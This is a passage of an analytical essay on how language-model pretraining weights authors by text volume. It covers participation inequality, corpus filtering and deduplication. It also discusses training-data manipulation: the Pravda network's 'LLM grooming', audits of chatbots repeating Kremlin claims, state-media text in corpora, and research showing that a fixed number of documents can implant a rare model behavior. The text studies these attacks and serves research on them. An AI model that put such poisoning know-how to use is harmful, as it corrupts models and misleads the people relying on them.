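Older research on voting also uses the phrase "maximum likelihood", but for a different purpose. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) contrast two views of voting. It may be a way to reach a compromise between people with different tastes, or there may be a correct outcome that each voter perceives imperfectly. On the second view, which goes back to Condorcet in the 18th century, the voting rule should choose the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable. Conitzer and Sandholm ask which common rules do this under some model of voters' errors, assuming that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every voter.

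Every rule that awards points by rank qualifies, including plurality and the Borda count. The single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular option round by round, qualifies as a way of ranking the options but not as a way of choosing one winner. The Bucklin rule, which picks the first option that a majority places near the top of their lists, does not qualify as either.

Conitzer and Sandholm treat each vote as evidence about a single right answer. In their error model for plurality, a vote for the right answer is twice as likely as a vote for the wrong one when there are two options, so 91 votes to 9 would favor "bad" by odds of more than a trillion trillion to one. More posts in the same ratio would make those odds even higher. Next-token prediction, by contrast, estimates how often people write each word, so its estimate for "bad" would still be 91% in a larger corpus with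 the same ratio.

Agreement among many witnesses is a reason to trust a model's most likely answer only if the witnesses are separate people. If the 91 posts count as one witness, there is one vote for "bad" and nine for "good", and the same method favors "good" by 256 to 1.

### Ballots that nobody meant to cast

The comparison with voting is weakest on consent. Most people whose text is in a corpus wrote for human readers, many of them long before language models existed. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay about people who write for AI, reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that anyone who posts publicly is already doing so, like it or not. The essay adds that a person who wants no part in this would have to stop writing. In an election, by contrast, people can abstain and still speak their minds.

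Text also differs from ballots in that people write sentences for many reasons besides expressing a choice. "My brother insists that pineapple on pizza is bad, and he is wrong" adds one more "bad" to the corpus, although its author disagrees. Novelists write speeches for villains, and historians quote propaganda. An ideal model would treat "My brother insists that" as context and distinguish this post from direct statements of opinion, but a finite model that lumps the two together would count the brother's opinion instead of the author's.

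The authors also don't all answer the same question. The electorate for each context is whoever happened to write there, and no one chose the questions. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that leaves important matters to a vote of all humans, living and dead. He doubts that the best way to vote would be "a whole writing career, rather than a short list of moral opinions".

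### Writing more and using more names

People can gain extra influence over a count by casting more ballots or by voting under several names. Only the first tactic works under volume weighting, and only the second works under author-equal weighting, which gives everyone who wrote the same total weight. Here is what the prolific poster could achieve under each rule if the nine occasional posters kept to one post each.

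| What the prolific poster does | "bad" under volume weighting | "bad" under author-equal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 post, 1 account | 10% | 10% |
| 91 posts, 1 account | 91% | 10% |
| 91 posts, 91 accounts | 91% | 91% |
| 910 posts, 1 account | 99% | 10% |

The poster's share is n / (n + 9) with n posts under volume weighting, and k / (k + 9) with k accounts under author-equal weighting. A cheat can therefore gain as much by adding accounts under author-equal weighting as by adding the same number of posts under volume weighting.

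No rule based only on how much each account wrote can prevent people from gaining weight both by writing more and by splitting their posts across accounts. Let g(n) be the weight of an account with n posts. If writing more never increases an account's weight, g has to be the same for every account that posted, and then opening a second account doubles a person's weight. If splitting never raises a person's total weight, g(a + b) has to be at least g(a) + g(b), so weight must grow at least in proportion to volume. Compromises still reward both tactics to some degree. If weight grew with the square root of volume, the prolific poster's 91 posts would give "bad" 51% from one account and 91% from 91 accounts. Blocking both tactics requires outside knowledge of which accounts belong to the same person.

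### Writers who address AI

Some people already write to influence models. Besides Branwen, who compared writing to voting, the most prominent is Cowen, who wrote in a Bloomberg column that he had begun to think of himself as writing for AI as well as for people. According to The American Scholar, he wants more influence over the world and hopes to teach AI systems about what he cares about. He also regards such writing as a person's best chance of intellectual immortality. Public relations advisers recommend clear structure and plenty of headings, and Cowen suggests being nice to models in case they favor people who praise them.

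The pretraining loss doesn't reward headings or flattery. The advice may work on a chatbot that searches the web, or on filters that developers apply to a corpus, but once a text is in the corpus, its weight depends on its length and number of copies. Alexander argues that if an AI takes a weighted average of everything people have written about religion, his essay on atheism will be "a drop in the ocean", and influence will go to the few people who publish 5,000 related novels. If the AI thinks the question through for itself, his essay will soon have nothing to add. The case for writing for AI needs a theory of how models form opinions that falls between these two, and he doesn't know of one. He also expects companies to train their models to be neutral on religion whatever the corpus contains.

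Religion is an extreme case because so many people have written about it. On a subject that twenty documents discuss, one more essay of average length has about 5% of the weight. The essay in The American Scholar leaves open whether such influence would compound from one generation of models to the next or fade as models reason more for themselves. It quotes Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, who thinks that if the influence fades, the result would be "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence".

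### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to gain influence through volume is a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda, after the Russian word for truth. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that their target was chatbots rather than human readers and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It warned, in a passage quoted by the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), that a model is more likely to absorb a larger set of pro-Russian narratives.

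Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots with 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate. It tested four chatbots in April 2025 by repeatedly giving them 13 prompts, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. The study criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false along with answers that endorsed it.

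The disagreement is partly about which questions to ask. All 34 citations of Pravda sites in the Harvard study came from narrow prompts on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which the researchers call data voids. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, deliberately built its questions from data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those cases and Claude in 28%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, from a denial to an unqualified yes.

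Results were different for questions that voters might ask. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. About 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, against 4.0% of answers in Latvian, but the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Open Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. Exposure to these sources did not rise before the election, so the researchers attributed the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

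None of these audits isolates the effect of pretraining. The assistants in the later studies search the web while answering, and a page's rank in search results does not depend on how many tokens its owner has published. Manipulation succeeded on subjects with little other coverage, as contextual weight would predict, but a search engine with no better pages to return would produce the same pattern.

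A developer can also cancel the effect of mass-produced text by leaving it out of training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda sites, and believed they were the first to do so.

### State media in the corpus

Research on Chinese state media provides better evidence on training itself. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open corpus of web text, for long word sequences that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. An author with a modest share of the corpus can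 therefore have a large contextual weight on the subjects that matter most to that author.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that removed such sites would have missed the other 88%. Other people had copied the text, and each copy added to the state's weight under someone else's name.

To test the effect, the researchers pretrained the open model Llama 2 further on Chinese documents and compared its answers with the original model's. After 6,400 scripted news articles, the further-trained model gave the more favorable answer about the Chinese government to almost 80% of Chinese prompts, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. The same number of articles would probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary corpus, because Llama 2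 had seen little Chinese text before and the new articles came last.

Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been a by-product of propaganda for human readers. They also point out that a state can censor as well as publish. An author's weight in a context is a fraction, and deleting other people's text raises it by shrinking the denominator. If someone removed eight of the nine posts in favor of pineapple on pizza, the probability of "bad" would rise to 99%. To get the same result by writing more, the prolific poster would need 819 posts instead of 91.

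### Acting together

People with little text of their own can combine. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced a theory of this in 2023 under the name algorithmic collective action. The group makes up a fraction α of the people whose data a company uses, and its members change their data in an agreed way. The company then trains on a mixture:

> training data = α · (the group's altered data) + (1 − α) · (everyone else's data)

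*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) defines the group's critical mass as the smallest α that achieves its aim. The critical mass depends on how rare the group's agreed signal is in other people's data and on the suboptimality gap, which is how much better some other answer fits everyone else's data than the answer the group wants.

Under the formula for contextual weight, a group that uses a phrase or topic has more weight in that context when other people rarely use it. Suppose 1% of a corpus's posts come from a group whose members mention a grandmother's recipe in every post. If one in ten of the other posts also mentions it, the group has about 9% of the weight whenever the recipe comes up. If only one in a thousand does, the group has about 91%.

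*Sync or Sink* (2025) examines groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly and finds that errors in the labels, the answers a program learns to predict, do more harm than other errors. Organizers may therefore do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger, careless one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several groups acting on the same system, where success depends on the groups' sizes and on how far their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provides bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. Both Battiloro papers study classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, so their results apply to language models only by analogy.

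*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that a group's success depends on its number of members as well as its share of users, so a fixed percentage of a larger platform's users may have more power over it. Researchers also found in 2025 that a roughly fixed number of documents can implant a rare behavior in a language model, however large the corpus. Contextual weight predicts this, because where almost nobody else writes, the group's share of the context stays close to 100% even if the corpus gains billions of tokens on other subjects. On a crowded subject, other people's text grows along with the corpus, so the same number of documents would have less and less influence.

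## How unevenly text is spread among people

The pizza community has 90 silent members, nine who post once and one who writes nearly everything. These proportions follow the 90-9-1 rule, a popular rule of thumb that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. Volume weighting gives a few people outsized influence only if real text is similarly concentrated among authors.

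### Where the 90-9-1 rule comes from

Jakob Nielsen, an expert on website usability, popularized the rule in an October 2006 article, which Slade (2007) copied to a mailing list in *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*. Nielsen called the pattern participation inequality and credited the first close study of it to Will Hill, who worked with him at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. Hill's 1992 paper with three colleagues examined the traces people leave on a document by editing and reading it. In 1998, a team led by Steve Whittaker that included Hill published a study of more than two million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web.

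The Usenet figures are much less lopsided than 90-9-1, partly because they leave out people who only read. The most active 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages, and people who posted only once wrote 27%. The 19,000 heavy posters therefore wrote about as many messages as the 580,000 one-time posters, so in a random sample of messages each heavy poster counted for about 30 one-time posters. Nielsen thought such a sample was a highly unfair way to judge how a community feels.

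His other examples don't fit the rule either. About 5% of internet users had a blog in 2006, and about 0.1% posted daily. Wikipedia had 68,000 active contributors, equal to 0.2% of its 32 million visitors in the United States, and the 1,000 most active people made about two-thirds of the edits.

Futurelab's *1990 rule outdated* (2012) reports on a large BBC study of British internet users, which suggested that the 90-9-1 model was out of date. It also mentions that the marketing blogger Ben McConnell had written about a "1% rule". Kim and Noh (2025) say in *Disproportionate Voices* that nobody has rigorously tested the model.

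### Three measures of inequality

The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of all text that the most prolific 1% or 10% of authors wrote. It depends on whether people who wrote nothing are counted. If 10 people in a community of 100 posted about pizza, the most prolific of them is 10% of the posters but 1% of the community.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to compare incomes, takes in the whole distribution. If x_i is the amount that person i wrote, n is the number of people and x̄ is the average amount, then

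> G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2 n² x̄)

The formula adds up the difference in text volume between every pair of people. G is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person in a large group writes everything.

The third measure, the effective number of authors, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

> effective number = 1 / Σ_a s_a²

The effective number of authors is 1/Σ s_a², where s_a is author a's share of the text. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly drawn tokens have the same author. If ten people each wrote a tenth of the text, the effective number is 10. In the pizza corpus, one person wrote 91% of the text and nine others wrote 1% each, so the sum is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01², or 0.829, and the effective number is about 1.2.

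| Measure | Ten people who posted | All 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% | 91% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Effective number of authors | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Silent members raise the Gini coefficient but do not change the effective number, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. If a fraction p of a community writes and the coefficient among the writers is G, the coefficient for the whole community is 1 − p(1 − G). Most studies count only people who posted at least once, so their coefficients are lower than they would be for a site's whole audience.

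Few studies give the effective number, but a top share puts a ceiling on it. If the top m authors out of n wrote a share s of the text, then

> effective number ≤ 1 / ( s²/m + (1 − s)²/(n − m) )

The two sides are equal when authors within the top group all wrote equal amounts and authors outside it also wrote equal amounts among themselves. Suppose a site has a million authors and the top 1% wrote 80% of the text. The effective number of authors is then at most about 15,600. This maximum is less than 2% of the authors, but it is still thousands of people, whereas one person wrote nearly all of the pizza corpus.

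### Social networks, forums and comment sections

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, studied Twitter use by asking a representative sample of the site's US adult users for access to their accounts. *Key takeaways from our new study of how Americans use Twitter* gives the results for 2019. *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts from June to September 2021.

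Kim and Noh collected 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on the most-read articles of Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared five Reddit communities with communities of the same names on Moltbook, a site that copies Reddit's design but whose members are AI agents. The comparison covered two weeks in early 2026 and topics such as philosophy and trading.

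| Source | Whom the count covers | What the most active wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, 1990s | People who posted | Top 3%: 25% |
| Twitter, 2019 | US adult users, including those who rarely tweet | Top 10%: 80% |
| Twitter, 2021 | US adult users with public accounts | Top 25%: 97% |
| Naver News, 2008–2020 | People who commented | Top 10%: 50% |
| Reddit, 2026 | People who posted or commented in two weeks | Top 1%: 13.5% |
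| Moltbook, 2026 | AI agents that posted or commented in two weeks | Top 1%: 47.7% |

Some of the contrast between Twitter and the others arises because the Reddit and Naver figures leave out anyone who wrote nothing, while the Twitter samples include people who rarely or never post. The median US adult on Twitter posted twice a month in 2019. In the 2021 sample, the median was 65 posts a month among the most active quarter and zero among everyone else.

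Tweet counts are also a poor guide to how much text a person wrote. In 2021, only 14% of posts by the most active quarter of users were original tweets, while 49% were retweets, which repeat someone else's words. If retweets reached a corpus as separate copies, they would give the original author more weight, as copies of Chinese state news do.

Reddit is the least concentrated source in the table. Its Gini coefficient was 0.47, against 0.84 on Moltbook, and about 63% of Reddit authors wrote only one post or comment. The effective number of authors is at most about 31,000 of 81,083 on Reddit, and at most about 220 of 5,042 agents on Moltbook. The busiest Moltbook agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments, nearly 6% of the Moltbook sample, while the busiest Reddit user wrote 216.

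The Reddit sample covers only two weeks, so it probably understates the inequality in a training corpus, which may hold many years of a site's text. Someone who comments twice a week would have four comments in the sample, compared with one for someone who comments once and never again. Over ten years, the ratio between them would be about 1,000 to one. Counting silent readers would also raise Reddit's coefficient, to 0.95 if nine out of ten members of these communities wrote nothing.

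Site-wide figures can also hide how concentrated authorship is within a subject, and that concentration determines contextual weight. The coefficient was 0.70 for Reddit's consciousness community and 0.46 for its technology community. On Naver, commenting was most unequal under political news, and inequality rose with an article's popularity and in the weeks before presidential elections. The most contested subjects in a corpus may therefore be the ones where the fewest people write most of the text.

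Reddit's prolific authors mostly write in a single community. Only 0.5% of all Reddit authors wrote in more than one of the five communities, compared with 34% of Moltbook's agents. A prolific Reddit user may therefore have a large weight in one kind of conversation and almost none in the others, while a prolific agent's weight is spread more widely. Moltbook's posts are public, so future corpora could include them.

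### How heavy writers differ from everyone else

Unequal volume would matter less if people who write a lot held the same views, and expressed them in the same tone, as people who write little. Kim and Noh tested one part of this by measuring hostility. They trained a language model on labeled Korean comments to classify comments as civil, uncivil (rude language and personal attacks) or hateful (attacks on a social group), then ran it on a random 1% of the comments from each of three groups.

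| Commenters, ranked by number of comments | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |
| Next 9% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Bottom 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |

Hateful comments were more than two and a half times as common among the top 1% of commenters as among the bottom 40%. The differences are small to moderate by the usual statistical convention, and they appeared with all four alternative language models that Kim and Noh tried. The gap was widest under political news. Because the data are observational, they don't show whether commenting a lot makes people hostile or hostile people comment more. The classifier may also miss coded insults.

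Kim and Noh also report that members of the top 1% posted 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter, depending on the subject, so they wrote 24% to 31% of the comments. If each person counted equally, this unusually hostile group would have 1% of the weight. An ideal model trained on the comments would give it about a quarter of the weight and would write hateful comments correspondingly more often.

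Frequent and infrequent tweeters differed mostly in age and purpose. In the 2021 data, 44% of people who averaged at least 20 tweets a month were under 30, compared with 20% of the rest, and 77% said they used the site to express their opinions, compared with 29%. Pew found the two groups fairly similar in other basic respects, so heavy posting doesn't always go with a different outlook. Even so, someone who used tweets to learn what Twitter users think would hear mainly from people who use the site to express their opinions.

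### Wikipedia by number of edits

Wikipedia is the easiest large source to study because it saves every version of every article. Most researchers count edits, meaning saved changes of any size. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt analyzed every edit to every article from 2001 to 2010, and Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017) reports their estimate that the top 1% of editors created about 80% of the content.

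Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) followed English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025, leaving out known bots and anonymous editors. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each month, counting only people who edited that month. For articles, it peaked at about 0.94 in 2002 and has stayed near 0.8 since 2005. The share of edits made by the top 1% of each month's editors has grown, as the number of editors has fallen faster than the number of edits.

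Monthly figures understate how concentrated the accumulated work is, for the same reason that two weeks of Reddit data do. *The elites and bourgeoisie* describes a 2007 analysis in which Felipe Ortega and Jesus Gonzalez-Barahona counted each Wikipedia editor's lifetime edits. They found a coefficient of 0.94, with about 90% of active editors making less than 10% of contributions. Their later monthly figures for the ten largest Wikipedias were between 0.80 and 0.85. A corpus contains the accumulated text, so the lifetime figure is the better guide.

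The pattern also appears in other languages and outside encyclopedias. *Early Onset of Structural Inequality in the Formation of Collaborative Knowledge, Wikipedia* (Yun, Lee and Jeong, 2018) examined 863 Wikimedia projects, including dictionaries and travel guides. Inequality rose quickly as a project grew, and the coefficient reached about 0.8 after roughly 10,000 edits. Inequality also rose when measured by bytes of text changed instead of the number of edits.

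Yun and colleagues conclude that a dominant group forms early and stays active. Matei instead describes one leading group replacing another over time. The difference affects volume weighting because turnover among leaders spreads the accumulated text over more people. Ortega and Gonzalez-Barahona's lifetime figure suggests that turnover, however common, has not made the distribution much more even.

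### Edits are not words

An edit can add a whole article or correct one comma. Suppose the pizza community writes a shared article. Each of the nine occasional posters adds 1,000 words in a single edit, and the prolific poster then makes 91 edits, each replacing one word. The prolific poster has made 91% of the edits but written about 1% of the words.

A dispute in 2006 concerned how unevenly the work on Wikipedia was spread among its users. Co-founder Jimmy Wales held that a small core of users did most of it. Fresh and New's *a new look at who writes wikipedia* (2006) quotes his figure that the most active 2%, some 1,400 people, had made 73.4% of the edits. The programmer and writer Aaron Swartz checked several articles by counting the letters each person had contributed to the latest version. Technology Liberation Front (2006) quotes his example, the article on the actor Alan Alda. By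 number of edits, seven of the article's top ten contributors were registered users, most of whom had made thousands of edits across the site.

Swartz found a different pattern when he counted letters. Fernhout (2009), in *Who Writes Wikipedia?*, quotes his explanation that an outsider typically adds a chunk of information in one edit, and insiders then reword and reformat it over several more. Insiders also make thousands of routine changes, such as renaming a category across the site. Swartz concluded that insiders make the vast majority of edits, while outsiders provide nearly all the content.

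*Aaron Swartz* (2006), a post on the blog Nonbovine Ruminations, pointed out a flaw in Swartz's method. Vandals often delete the whole text of a popular page, and a simple comparison of versions credits whoever restores it with writing all of it. If regulars do most of the restoring, this error would have made outsiders look less important than they were, so it doesn't by itself explain Swartz's result. But he looked at only a few articles, and larger studies have found that regulars play a much bigger part.

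*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) summarizes a study by Aniket Kittur and colleagues. Users with at least 10,000 edits had made about 20% of all edits by mid-2006, but about 30% of the changes measured by words added and deleted. They were also more likely than occasional editors to add words rather than delete them. Counting words instead of edits raised these users' share, whereas Swartz's argument predicts that it would fall.

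Priedhorsky and colleagues weighted words by readership. An author gets one "persistent word view" each time a reader opens an article containing a word the author wrote. People who restore deleted text get no credit for it, which deals with the objection to Swartz's count. The researchers estimated 34 trillion such views from September 2002 to October 2006. The 10% of editors with the most edits accounted for 86% of the views, and the top 0.1%, about 4,200 people, accounted for 44%.

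These shares leave out anonymous editors, who wrote the words that received about a quarter of the 34 trillion views. With them included, the top 0.1% would have about a third of all views. By the ceiling formula, the effective number of registered authors, weighted by readership, was at most about 22,000 out of 4.2 million.

The same data show that edit counts can be very misleading. Bots held nine of the top ten places by number of edits and at least 20 of the top 50, but by word views they held none of the top ten and only two of the top 50.

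### The unit closest to training tokens

The pretraining loss counts a word once for each copy in the corpus, however many people have read it. An author's weight therefore depends on how many of their words are in the text when somebody collects it. Words that other editors deleted before then count only if the corpus also includes an older copy.

*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) comes closest to measuring how unevenly text is spread among people. It uses WikiWho, a program that traces each word or punctuation mark to the person who first added it, even if others later deleted and restored it. In an earlier test, the program identified the right author 95% of the time. In all of English Wikipedia up to October 2016, it found about 13.5 billion tokens, of which 7.7 billion (57%) were still in the articles. TokTrack's tokens are whole words, punctuation marks and pieces of page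 markup, whereas a language model's may be parts of words, but this difference is probably minor for comparing authors.

Flöck and colleagues found that, in most months since 2007, registered users had added more than 80% of the text that lasted at least 48 hours. This is evidence against the view that casual visitors write most of Wikipedia, although a registered user may have made only one edit. Flöck and colleagues add that a small group of registered users wrote "the vast majority of sustained content", but they don't give the group's size or exact share. Surviving text is the best unit, but without those figures the result can't be compared directly with Matei and Britt's 80%.

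More recently, *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) traced coarser units, such as sentences, links and templates, through the history of French Wikipedia to April 2026. A sentence keeps its original author even after other people reword up to about half of it. This helps in studying how editors work together, but it credits the first author with words that others wrote. Only 19% of the tracked elements were sentences, so much of what editors add to Wikipedia isn't prose.

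Joubert's data also show that people are hard to count. The French edition has 1.3 million registered contributors and 7.3 million contributors known only by an internet address, who made 15% of the revisions. One person may use many addresses over the years, and many people may share one. When a heavy contributor's work is divided among several names, every measure in this section understates how unevenly the text is spread.

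### How far the premise holds

The third premise combines two claims. The first, that most people write little or nothing, has strong support everywhere it has been studied. The second, that a small minority writes most of the text, is well supported for Wikipedia and Twitter, although the minority's exact share on Wikipedia is less certain in words than in edits. The claim is less accurate for Korean news comments, where the top tenth wrote half, and it is false for the two-week Reddit sample, where 99% of the authors wrote 86.5% of the posts and comments. Longer samples would probably show more concentration on Reddit, but this evidence does not justify applying the 90-9-1 figures there.

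The evidence for research papers is indirect. Yun and colleagues counted papers per author from 1996 and patents per inventor or applicant from 2000, and found Gini coefficients of about 0.8 in the countries that produced the most. A count of papers doesn't show which co-author wrote the text or how long each paper was.

The evidence is weakest for books and news. The studies above rely on websites that show an account name or IP address beside each contribution, and no comparable study measures how much of the world's books or journalism comes from its most prolific authors. A HuffPost article applies Swartz's observation to publishing, where outsiders write the books and insiders edit them, but offers no data. News is also harder to attribute, because a wire agency's story may appear on hundreds of sites under different bylines, and it isn't clear whether to count the reporter or the agency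 as its author.

Text is probably spread more unequally in a corpus that mixes books, news and social media than on any single website in these studies. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens. At two tweets a month and 30 tokens a tweet, the median US adult on Twitter in 2019 would need about 167 years to write as much. A reporter who files 500 words on 200 days of the year writes a book's worth of text annually. Even if every book author had written exactly one book, and every reporter the same number of articles, each would still have written far more than almost everyone who only posts online. These gaps between kinds of writer add to the gaps within each website.

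## What corpus builders do to the weights

Counting posts, edits and words shows how much people wrote, but the training loss counts only the text that reaches the model. Developers throw away most of what they collect and run some of the rest through training more than once. An author's weight therefore depends on three quantities:

> effective tokens = tokens written × share that survives × number of repetitions
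>
> E_a = N_a · s_a · r_a

Here s_a is the fraction of author a's text that survives collection and filtering, and r_a is the average number of times training goes through that text. A repeated token adds another term to the loss, just as a new token would, so the earlier derivation still holds with E_a in place of N_a. The author's share is E_a divided by the total effective tokens of all authors. Contextual weight uses the same three quantities, measured only on text in one context.

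In the following example, with invented numbers, a forum regular has written 100 times as much as an occasional contributor to an encyclopedia.

| | Forum regular | Encyclopedia contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share on pages that a crawler can reach | 20% | 100% |
| Share of those pages that passes the filters | 5% | 80% |
| Passes through the surviving text | 1 | 3 |
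| Effective tokens | 100,000 | 240,000 |

The forum regular ends up with less than half the contributor's weight.

### What crawlers reach

Most of the web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose software follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. The software doesn't log in to websites, so it misses emails, private messages, closed groups and posts visible only to members. Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away. Someone who writes all day in group chats therefore gets no more weight from those messages than someone who writes nothing, unless a developer gets the text another way. Reddit, for example, has sold Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

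Popularity can also decide what enters a corpus. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public re-creation of that corpus. They found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents, and that the largest suppliers were news organizations such as the BBC and The Guardian. They also describe Books3, a collection of pirated books in the Pile. According to early analyses, its most common authors were British and American writers of romance, mystery and children's books, such as Danielle Steel.

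### Quality filters

Developers then filter out pages they consider worthless, such as spam and menus, often using simple rules. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual web corpus that reuses rules from FineWeb, a widely used English one. A document must have 50 to 100,000 words, at least two very common words such as "the", and no more than a tenth of its characters in repeated lines. Each post in the pizza community is five words long, so it would fail the length rule on a page of its own. It might survive in a long thread, because the rule applies to the whole page.

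C4, an older web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that this removed headings. The filter would also have removed every pizza post, since none ends in a full stop.

Together the filters remove nearly all of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested the filters behind DCLM, a public web corpus. Three of them, each used alone, kept 28%, 45% and 50% of the text, and a fuller set kept 13%. DCLM's builders then removed duplicates and, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), kept the 10% of the remaining text that a classifier ranked highest. If that 10% is measured in tokens, only about 1% of the original text was left. It became the web portion of the training corpus for OLMo 2, an open research model. A writer whose pages all passed the classifier would have kept ten times the average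 share of their text in that step.

The best evidence on whose writing such classifiers favor comes from a study of the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, so it gives a page a higher score the more the page resembles the first group. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

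Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a gain of one percentage point, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and length mattered much more. Among opinion articles, doubling the length was associated with a gain of nine points, and an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. In a separate test, articles from unreliable news outlets scored about the same as articles from reliable ones.

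The effect of length matters most for volume weighting. If one person writes 100,000 tokens in long articles and another writes 100,000 in brief comments, this kind of filter will keep more of the first person's text. The study covers a single genre and doesn't track individual authors, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for any one person.

Filters can also disadvantage whole groups of writers. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open corpora often underrepresent African American Language, and notes that C4's list of banned words was already known to remove it disproportionately. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite quality filters as an example of how developers' unstated values enter a system.

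Some developers now use one language model to select the training text for another. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses a small Alibaba model to score documents by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts them. If a filter removes high-perplexity text, it is likely to favor people who write like the authors with the most text in the small model's own corpus, so volume weighting in that model would affect whose writing is used to train the next one.

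The trend could reverse. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. If developers respond by filtering less, the fraction of text that survives will vary less between authors, and each author's effective weight will move closer to their raw text volume.

### Removing duplicates

Exact deduplication keeps one copy from each set of identical documents, and fuzzy deduplication does the same for documents that share most of their wording. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes software that does this across trillions of tokens. Deduplication prevents copies from adding to an author's weight, but it doesn't reduce the weight of an author who writes many different texts.

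In the pizza corpus, the prolific poster's 91 posts are identical, and so are the "good" posts from nine different people. Exact deduplication leaves one of each, so the probability of "bad" falls from 91% to 50%. If the prolific poster had worded every complaint differently, all 91 would have survived against a single "good" post, and the probability of "bad" would have risen to 99%. Deduplication can thus reduce the weight of people who happen to agree in the same words.

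Comparing whole documents also misses a copied passage in an otherwise original page. Waight and colleagues found many copies of Chinese state media text in CulturaX even though its builders had already removed duplicate documents. Developers also sometimes exempt sources they trust from deduplication. The recipe in *Decouple Searching from Training* removes duplicates from most datasets but leaves small, high-quality ones as they are.

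### Mixing weights

Developers also decide how often training draws on each source. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it sampled the sources it considered better more often than in proportion to their size. Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the tokens collected for GPT-3 but 3% of the training mixture. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of the web crawl, so a sentence from Wikipedia had seven or eight times the weight of an equally long sentence from the crawl. A small group of editors wrote most of Wikipedia, so this gave more weight to people who were already prolific.

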